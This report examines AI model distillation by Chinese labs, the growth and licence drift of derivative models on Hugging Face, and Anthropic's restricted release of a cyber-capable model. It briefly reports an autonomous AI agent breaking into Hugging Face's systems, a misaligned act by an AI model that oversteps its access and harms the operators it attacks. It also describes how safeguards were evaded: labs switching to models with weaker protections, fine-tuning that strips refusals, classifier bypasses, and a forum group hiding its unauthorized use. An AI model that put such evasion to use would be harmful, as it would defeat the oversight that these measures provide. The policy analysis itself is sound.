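Evidence from 2023 suggested that distillation copied little more than style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the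 training examples covered well. Adding more examples barely helped, while using a larger base model helped a lot.

DeepSeek, by contrast, found that a model with 32 billion weights improved much more by learning from its reasoning model R1 than by reinforcement learning without a teacher. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples made with R1. On the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6 percent, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The same base model scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

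Both findings can be right. The 2023 students were weak models trained mostly on short answers, while DeepSeek's students started from much stronger base models and trained on R1's full reasoning. DeepSeek also tested them on mathematics, where careful step-by-step work matters more than knowing obscure facts. Because DeepSeek owned the teacher and had full access to its outputs, its result shows what is possible under ideal conditions.

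A third experiment is closer to what an outsider can do. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions, each paired with reasoning from a Gemini model that displayed its working at the time. The student's score on the same competition rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. The test had only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss. A small number of well-chosen examples can bring out an ability that the base model nearly has, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may have mattered even though MiniMax had 13 million.

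Anthropic wrote in September that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" in programming, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help someone reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings and published no figures with them. The 2025 experiments make them plausible, but the claim about dangerous capabilities is harder to judge without numbers.

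It is difficult to tell how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from distillation. Z.ai attributes all of the model's gains in hacking over GLM-5.2 to later training. Anthropic reports that before the release, Z.ai turned public collections of software flaws into exercises, had another American company's best model solve them and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions. Both accounts can be true, since distillation is one form of later training. If Anthropic is right, some of the ability that became downloadable on 28 August came from models whose weights never left their developers' servers.

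Safeguards transfer less reliably than skills. Anthropic argues that they do not transfer at all, but Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models picked up some of ChatGPT's habit of avoiding toxic text. The difference probably comes from the training examples. A student model can learn refusals if the distiller keeps them in the data, but someone collecting programming answers has no reason to include them. Filters and monitoring are separate systems on the developer's servers, so a student model can't learn them.

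Sources disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

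The insiders' view is easier to defend. Distillation needs a strong base model, and a few million answers aren't enough to build one. Distillation seems to help most in the last stages of training, which have become very important, so even if it is only "one factor", it may be a big one. A proper test would be to train the same base model with and without the American models' answers. The labs could do this, but they have little incentive to publish the result.

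ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison. In 2023 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models, accepting that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). ByteDance is not among the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. Nobody has measured the ban's effect on its progress.

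### The crackdown and the chip limits

A developer can respond to distillation while it is happening, but not to what someone does with a model's weights after downloading them. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It also blocks requests that its detection systems recognise as distillation, and can require customers to prove their identity. Claude summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

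These measures have limits. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another. The measures also affect honest customers, who can no longer check the full reasoning behind an answer. The American security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That might spoil the data, but a wrongly suspected company would get worse answers without knowing why.

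Some evidence suggests that the controls worked. Z.ai gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest publicly available model, as a source of hacking skills after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

In November, Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed more effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

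These reports are probably the best evidence that distillation mattered, because losing the answers would not have hurt a lab that gained nothing from them. But the reports come from a few anonymous people, and a lab that is behind schedule may want to blame someone else. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model Z.ai had been building on, which could by itself have caused a delay. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in the meantime.

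Moonshot responded by turning to models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). By December, many Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from the latest Gemini models, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026) added that Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. Any single company's controls therefore do less to prevent distillation than they appear to, because they mostly divert distillers to another company's model as long as a comparable one is easier to distil.

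Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from American chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. The rule came too late to explain much of GLM-5.5's missed November target, but one of Reuters' sources thought it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot rents computing power abroad. If it loses that access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Z.ai is less exposed because it has begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips.

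Anthropic argued in February that chip limits also restrict distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is true of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to attempt each task many times, but much less true of copying answers. With 750 chips, the 3,500 hours of H100 time in the earlier example would take less than five hours, while the roughly 2.8 million hours used to train DeepSeek's V3 on similar chips would take about five months.

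The limits therefore make base models hard to build, but copying another model's answers is still cheap. They may even make copying more attractive, because a lab with less computing power to find answers by trial and error gains more from using someone else's. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can have an American model solve a difficult problem once and then reuse the answer in its own training.

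### A loss without a release date

Once MiniMax had saved an answer, Anthropic could not delete it, and once MiniMax had trained a model on that answer, banning the accounts removed nothing from the model. This happened gradually over millions of exchanges, none of which mattered on its own, so no single event was equivalent to the LLaMA torrent.

Hardly anyone could see the distillation while it was happening. Anthropic could see parts of it, sometimes only afterward, and the public learned in September about campaigns that had run from March to July. Moonshot's customers didn't know they were talking to Claude. When a company buys recorded conversations, as SenseTime did, even the developer of the model being copied may see only ordinary customers. The release of a good model by a Chinese lab also doesn't show whether the model owes a lot to distillation or very little.

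For misuse by the general public, the decisive event is still a release of weights, though the student's rather than the teacher's. While Moonshot keeps a distilled model on its own servers, it can restrict access, and strangers can't remove the model's safeguards. Once the student's weights are released, anyone can remove those safeguards, and can also distil the student with its probabilities and reasoning fully visible. But if the worry is that a rival company or government will gain the teacher's abilities, the rival already has them before it publishes anything.

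Developers can at least slow the flow of answers to student models, and how much that helps depends on what they want to protect. A lead over competitors needs constant renewal, and old answers lose value as models improve, which is presumably why MiniMax moved to the new Claude model within a day. Every month of effective controls therefore helps preserve that lead. If the concern is instead a fixed level of ability, such as being able to build working cyberattacks, controls help only until a student model reaches that level, because they do nothing about models that already have the ability.

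## Model families on Hugging Face: how derivatives accumulate

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people make their own versions, and many upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face says it had more than 3 million public models by November 2026. Every popular open-weight model now has derivatives, as LLaMA and Stable Diffusion did early on, usually without a leak or a dispute. Researchers can count the uploaded versions because they are public, unlike the answers a competitor collects for distillation.

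### Rebuilding the family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face using the models' metadata, without comparing their weights. Each model's metadata is a short structured record of its licence, languages, purpose and so on. One kind of tag in that record identifies the parent model and whether the new one derives from it by fine-tuning, quantization, an adapter or a merge. Laufer and colleagues downloaded all the records and drew an arrow from every named parent to its child.

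Their tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 models over five generations. IBM's model has 18 direct children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, and the other 128 models all descend from those two. A family can therefore grow mainly through one or two of its members.

Most model families are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links between parent and child models. In 40,922 cases, the parent was itself a fine-tune of another model, and only 10,965 chains went back a generation further. Roughly four in five recorded fine-tunes therefore come directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. A few lines of descent extend to nearly 40 generations.

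The ten largest families grew in an S-shape, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Many innovations spread this way, but the largest families are a skewed sample because a model that attracted no interest could not be among them. The later slowdown shows that people added fewer new models to a family, but they may have kept using the existing ones.

The map depends on uploaders naming the parent model. A fine-tuned model without a parent tag looks like an original. Laufer and colleagues also point out that developers often list each size of a model as a separate base, so two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 count as unrelated. Models that companies fine-tune privately don't appear. If someone published a model distilled from Claude, it would appear as a child of the base model it started from, with no link to Claude.

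The trees therefore give a minimum estimate of how many models are related. They are probably least complete for the models an investigator would most want to trace, because someone who hides a model under a meaningless name, as the volunteers reuploading Civitai's celebrity models did, has little reason to record where it came from.

### What children inherit

Laufer and colleagues borrowed their next step from biology and treated the metadata as a model's DNA. They turned each record into a list of numbers, one for each term, with rare terms counting for more. They then compared pairs of records:

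similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two lists. The result is 1 if the records contain the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. Suppose a parent's record contains "gemma, English, French", one child's contains "apache-2.0, English, medical" and another's contains "apache-2.0, English, legal". Ignoring the extra weight for rare terms, each child scores 0.33 with the parent because they share one term in three, and the children score 0.67 with each other because they share two.

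In the real families, too, relatives resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If fine-tuning changed the records at random, siblings should have been closer to their parent than to each other, so people must tend to change them in the same direction.

This finding is about labels, though, and doesn't show that the models behave alike. Two people who fine-tune a model with the same software may automatically get many of the same terms in their labels, even if one wants a model that writes poetry and the other wants one that gives tax advice.

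The licence differed between parent and derivative in 15 percent of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes went from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement and forbids uses such as generating pornography. When derivatives of these models changed licence, they most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rules. Some models under a licence that bans commercial use also had derivatives under MIT, which allows it.

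Laufer and colleagues say only that such changes might violate the original terms. Some may be legitimate, for instance if the uploader had permission. But an uploader can't normally cancel the parent model's terms by listing a different licence, and carelessness probably explains most of these cases better than thousands of private agreements would. The next person to download the model sees a permissive licence and may never learn that the original developer banned certain uses. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion relied on people passing on this kind of rule.

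A derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is also about half as long as its parent's on average. About 30 percent of derivatives have cards whose wording shows that software generated at least part of the text. These cards are unlikely to describe how fine-tuning affected the model's behaviour.

### How safeguards weaken

The metadata doesn't show whether a derivative still refuses harmful requests. A downloaded model's only built-in safeguard is its refusal training, and fine-tuning can weaken that even when nobody intends it to.

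In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 on ordinary instructions and answers, including the Stanford team's Alpaca examples. They then gave it harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share that got the worst possible grade rose from 0.3 to 16 percent. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data through OpenAI's paid service, which OpenAI can still change or end, the share rose from 5.5 to 32 percent.

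The likely reason is that almost all of the examples show a model doing what the user asks, so training on them makes refusal less likely in general. Adding some examples of refusals reduces the damage, but a hobbyist making a recipe assistant may not think to do this. The loss was partial, and the models tested were from 2023. Nobody seems to have measured refusals across several generations of a real model family, so it is unclear whether small losses add up.

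Other people remove the refusals on purpose. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified 8,608 repositories (a repository is one model's page and files) containing language models modified this way. In tests on 20 of them, the modified models complied with 80 percent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 percent for unmodified models.

That is well under 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face, but the low percentage isn't very reassuring, because a person who wants such a model needs only one. The number of repositories is also a poor measure of the danger. More than half used a file format for running models on home computers, so many were probably conversions of the same modified models. The capability of the best of these models matters more, which is why some developers now fine-tune their own models for harmful tasks before deciding whether to publish them.

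Fewer refusals can also help defenders. In 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Leading closed models refused to analyse the captured attack code, so the company's staff ran a quantized copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

### Counting Qwen's derivatives

Alibaba's Qwen models now have more derivatives than any other family. In its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 of them, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Google came second with 82,506. From January to July, people added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day.

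Other counts from the same year differ a great deal:

| Published in 2026 | Qwen derivatives | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|
| March | Over 113,000 | Hugging Face, derivatives of the Qwen family |
| March | Over 200,000 | Hugging Face, every model that tags Qwen |
| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face, Qwen-based derivatives on its site |
| August | Over 300,000 | Alibaba, in a statement to the press |
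| November | Over 170,000 | Hugging Face, models built on Qwen |

Hugging Face's two March figures (2026) differ by more than 87,000 because the larger one counts every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's figure, which is about twice Hugging Face's. Alibaba also runs its own distribution site, ModelScope (TNW, *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*), so it may have been counting models that are not on Hugging Face. It also has an incentive to prefer the broadest definition, since that gives the highest count.

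Even Hugging Face's own numbers are not quite consistent. At 210 a day, the five months from March to August would have added about 31,500 derivatives, bringing the total to around 144,500. The March figure may have come from older data, or the August count may have included more kinds of model. From August to November the increase was around 170 a day, so growth was fairly steady but does not seem to have sped up.

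Hugging Face's conclusion that individual launches are not the only thing driving Qwen's adoption may be true, but the steady rate it relied on is weak evidence. Alibaba has published more than 460 open models. If each one attracts a burst of derivatives that then fades, and the next arrives before the burst is over, the total will rise in almost a straight line. Qwen's steady overall growth is therefore compatible with S-shaped growth in single families.

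In March, Hugging Face reported that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, and that developers who stop releasing updates tend to lose share quickly. On that pattern, Qwen's growth would probably slow within months if Alibaba stopped releasing models. TNW reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Such limits could not recall existing Qwen models, but they could leave people abroad building on increasingly outdated ones.

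A new derivative also no longer means that a person did much work. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. As that share grows, the number of derivatives will become a worse measure of how many people are adapting models.

### What each kind of derivative adds

A table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, breaks down a smaller total of 134,553 Qwen derivatives. About 70 percent were adapters, 21 percent fine-tunes and 7 percent quantized copies. These shares are rough. The table has no merges for any of its 20 organisations, although Laufer and colleagues found merges on the site. It has only 9,564 quantized copies of Qwen models, while the August report counted 28,531 conversions to GGUF alone, the format that the program llama.cpp uses, so the two counts evidently followed different rules.

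Adapters and fine-tunes can give a model a new skill, style or area of knowledge. Laufer and colleagues found, however, that derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents and that the change is mostly towards English. A developer in Vietnam may still get a much better Vietnamese model by fine-tuning Qwen, but most people who fine-tune seem to be narrowing a general model to a particular job.

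Quantized copies add no ability, but they let people run the model on cheaper hardware, as happened with LLaMA. Qwen's team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions, so outsiders largely determined when people with ordinary computers could use each model.

The first good conversion can bring a model to thousands of new users, while the tenth may add almost nothing. The conversions average about 62 for each of the 460 Qwen models. Some of these will be conversions of other people's fine-tunes, and users with different machines need different file sizes, but a lot of the total must still be duplication.

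A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, it becomes 0.3 in the merged model. Merging needs no training, so it takes little compute, and it sometimes produces a model with skills from each parent. It generally works only if the parents have the same structure, and it works best if they come from the same base model. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be much rarer than the other kinds.

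Serving software can do more for a model's practical reach than thousands of derivatives. Once llama.cpp supports a model's design, anyone can convert that model and every fine-tune with the same design to GGUF, the file format llama.cpp uses. By August 2026, GGUF versions existed of models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights. Agent software lets a model use files, browsers and other programs without anyone changing its weights. Either kind of software may already work well with a model when its developer publishes it, or may take months to do so.

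The number of distinct fine-tunes that people keep using and the date of the first usable quantized version would give a better estimate of practical reach than a count of all derivatives. Hugging Face's download figures can help, though they have their own problems.

### Most derivatives are hardly used

By August 2026, 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 total downloads, and 1.5 percent of repositories accounted for 99.2 percent of all downloads, according to The AI Wire. In March, Hugging Face had put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. The site grew from over 2 million models to just under 3 million between the two reports. Even if nobody had downloaded any of the new models, that share would have risen only to about two thirds, so the two reports must have counted differently. Both still show that a large share of models have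 few downloads.

Download counts do not show how many people use a model. AI World notes that they include repeat downloads by the same user, sometimes to make a model look more popular. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, filters out extreme jumps, such as those of more than 10 million for one small Qwen model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) assembled the site's weekly download history from 2020 to August 2025 and analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. By contrast, the August 2026 report gave a figure of 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for a single model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers for search engines. Most of those downloads must come from servers that fetch the model automatically.

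None of the 25 most downloaded models in August 2026 was published that year, and 13 dated from 2022. Some of those 13 are probably older, because Hugging Face dates everything uploaded before 2 March 2022 to that day. Models with fewer than a billion weights accounted for 83 percent of all downloads, and models with more than 100 billion for 1 percent.

Large models can matter even when they have few downloads. A hosting company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to a million customers. Downloads can also overstate use, as when a badly configured test server downloads a tiny model a thousand times a day. Hugging Face warns that its figures leave out API use and private deployments. Download figures are fairly good evidence that a derivative with 12 downloads has had little effect, but much weaker evidence of how influential the popular models are.

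The people who adapt models matter as a group. Hugging Face reported in March that models from independent developers rose from 17 percent of downloads before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. It also reported that many of these developers quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. So most derivatives can be nearly useless while a few determine which models ordinary users can run.

### Base models and the people who adapt them

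The number of derivatives depends on more than the quality of the base model, and the strongest models often don't have the most. DeepSeek's R1 was the most liked model on Hugging Face in early 2026, but all of DeepSeek's models together have only 7,439 derivatives in the breakdown that lists 134,553 for Qwen. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that adoption of new open models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot was quite limited in 2025. These companies mostly publish very large models, which few people can afford to fine-tune. Qwen comes in many sizes, usually under a permissive licence, and Alibaba updates it often.

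A developer can accumulate many derivatives even with few base models. Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, had 38,823 derivatives from 17 base models, and 97 percent of the derivatives were adapters. An image model that is good at faces and styles gives many people a reason to make a small addition to it.

A model family's best performance does not seem to improve much as derivatives accumulate. In late 2026, most of the open models tested on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, scored below 10 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. Years of community fine-tuning had not closed that gap. Similarly, in the 2023 experiments on imitating ChatGPT, a better base model helped much more than additional examples.

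But later training can matter a great deal when a well-funded lab does it. GLM-5.3 had the same base as GLM-5.2, and further training more than doubled its score at building working cyberattacks. Hugging Face could list a model like that as one more fine-tune among thousands, so the number of derivatives would barely change even though the new model might be more dangerous than all the others combined.

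The worst thing anyone can do with a model family therefore depends mostly on the base model and any expensive training added to it, while the cheaper derivatives mostly affect how many people can use the family and for what. An unskilled user who already has a version that runs on their computer and doesn't refuse requests gains little if the family grows from 1,000 members to 100,000.

This accumulation also gives the makers of popular base models some lasting influence. Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were built on Chinese ones. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that when developers publish weights without the data and code, their design decisions become the defaults for everyone downstream. Anyone can switch to another base model, but they may have to remake their adapters and retest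 everything.

The concentration of downloads makes oversight more practical. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5 percent of the total, account for nearly all downloads, and a hosting site could monitor those much more closely than all 3 million. It could check whether popular derivatives still refuse dangerous requests, and restore missing licence terms. Civitai's experience suggests that removing the worst derivatives would reduce casual use without eliminating the copies. Monitoring popular models would also miss a dangerous one that only a few people had downloaded.

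## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: restricted access and how fast others caught up

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without publishing its weights or selling access to the public. The company judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. OpenAI had mostly staged GPT-2's release by model size, but Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview by user, starting with organisations that maintain widely used software so that they could fix it before attackers had a comparable model.

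### Who got access

Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

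SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cited reports that the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had access to the model by late April, and that the Treasury wanted it.

A small group got around the restriction on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that the group, from a private online forum, had been using the model since the announcement. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE, and the group had reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond one outside supplier's systems.

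One careless or disloyal recipient was enough to leak LLaMA's weights, which could not then be recalled. The forum users only had access to a hosted model, and Anthropic could cut them off. But for two weeks Anthropic either didn't notice them or didn't stop them, and a more hostile group could have done a lot of harm in that time.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. This brought the total to roughly 200 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. On 6 October, the company opened a broader scheme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access.

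### A public version, and nineteen days without it

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had adequate safeguards. Anthropic had presumably almost finished its safeguards by then, but anyone who relied on the statement to predict the timing of the release got very little warning.

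Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to Glasswing participants on the same day with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for risky requests. If a request appears to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although the testers in those runs were not trying to get around the classifiers.

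The launch therefore gave the public most of what the new model could do, but much less of the ability that had worried Anthropic in April. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it could study attacks spread over many requests.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

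The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a partial way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reported that several weaker public models could find the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations.

This is a clear example of revocable access. Anthropic removed a model from its customers within hours, changed its safeguards and restored it. Meta and Stability AI could not have done that with the copies people had downloaded. Some of the harm fell on the people the programme was meant to help, since defenders lost Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so defenders could presumably go back to Mythos Preview until access returned.

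### Lead time minus patching time

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls this kind of programme "differential access" in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. The idea is that the same ability helps attackers and defenders, so it matters who has it first. How much the defenders gain depends on how long they have and how quickly they can fix things:

margin = lead time − patching time

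Lead time runs from the day defenders get the model to the day attackers can use something comparable without effective safeguards. Patching time starts the same day and ends when users have installed a fix for a given flaw. It includes finding the flaw, checking that it is real, telling the software's maintainers, writing the fix and distributing it.

Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 30 and needs 30 days to verify and report it. The maintainer takes 14 days to write a patch, which is the average Anthropic has given for serious flaws. Users then get 45 days to install it, about as long as researchers usually wait after a patch before publishing the details. The flaw is closed on day 119. An otherwise identical flaw that waits 60 more days for somebody to check it is closed on day 179.

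| Lead time | Flaw closed on day 119 | Flaw closed on day 179 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (about four months) | 1 day to spare | 59 days exposed |
| 210 days (about seven months) | 91 days to spare | 31 days to spare |

The first 30 days of searching and the waiting times are invented, but the example shows why a single figure for the head start is misleading. The same programme can protect some software and leave other software exposed, depending on how long each flaw waits in a queue. The head start also differs between attackers, and it was zero for the people in the forum.

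A negative margin doesn't mean an attack will happen. An attacker still has to find that particular flaw and have a reason to use it, and attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. But a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to update may be worse off for a while.

### How large the jump was

Lead time depends partly on how far ahead Mythos Preview really was. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptionally powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the press had been far too credulous. His *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) describes the programme as "a fantastic PR move" and says Mythos was not better than other models at finding flaws.

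Three days later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was two to three months ahead.

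Epoch found two reasons why some people had considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal. Some testers had used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing participants received. Others had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, so the results could not show a difference.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch counted serious published flaws in the software of 21 notable organisations, and the number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But those organisations had also just received a lot of free computing. At Mythos Preview's list price, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output, and an older model with that budget might have found many of the same flaws.

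Results varied widely between projects. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Of the five findings reported to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a minor vulnerability. The maintainers had already run several other AI tools over the code, which may have left little for Mythos Preview to find. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

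Schneier was therefore partly right about discovery, though "just not true" is too strong, and his objection doesn't address exploitation. If older public models could already find many of the flaws, restricting Mythos Preview did little to hide them from attackers. The restriction mainly denied attackers a better way to turn flaws into attacks, while the credits and publicity got defenders to look for the flaws.

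### Rivals and open-weight models

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. At least one company, OpenAI, took less time. By July, its GPT-5.6 Sol had done better than Mythos 5 on a simulated attack against a company network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Mythos 5 was slightly stronger than Mythos Preview, so on that one test Anthropic's lead over its closest rival had lasted about three months at most.

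GPT-5.6 Sol was a closed model. Open-weight models threaten the defenders' lead more directly, because anyone can remove their safeguards. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far behind open-weight models were by testing two of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against closed models of different ages (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

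The first part had 70 short tasks on specific security skills. Eighteen suited technical people with little security experience, eight suited experts with ten years or more, and the rest were in between. Each model got five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

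For the second part, AISI used simulated networks. The one it described in detail has about 20 machines, and an attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

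AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months is the range across these two kinds of test on GLM-5.2, the better of the two open-weight models, not a margin of error around one measurement. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One full run on the simulated network |
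|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

Someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with tasks the model sometimes gets right, but not with a step it can't do at all. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not consistently.

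AISI noted several limits to its study. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. Because there were few simulated networks, AISI trusts the seven-month figure less than the four-month one. It could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep to a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

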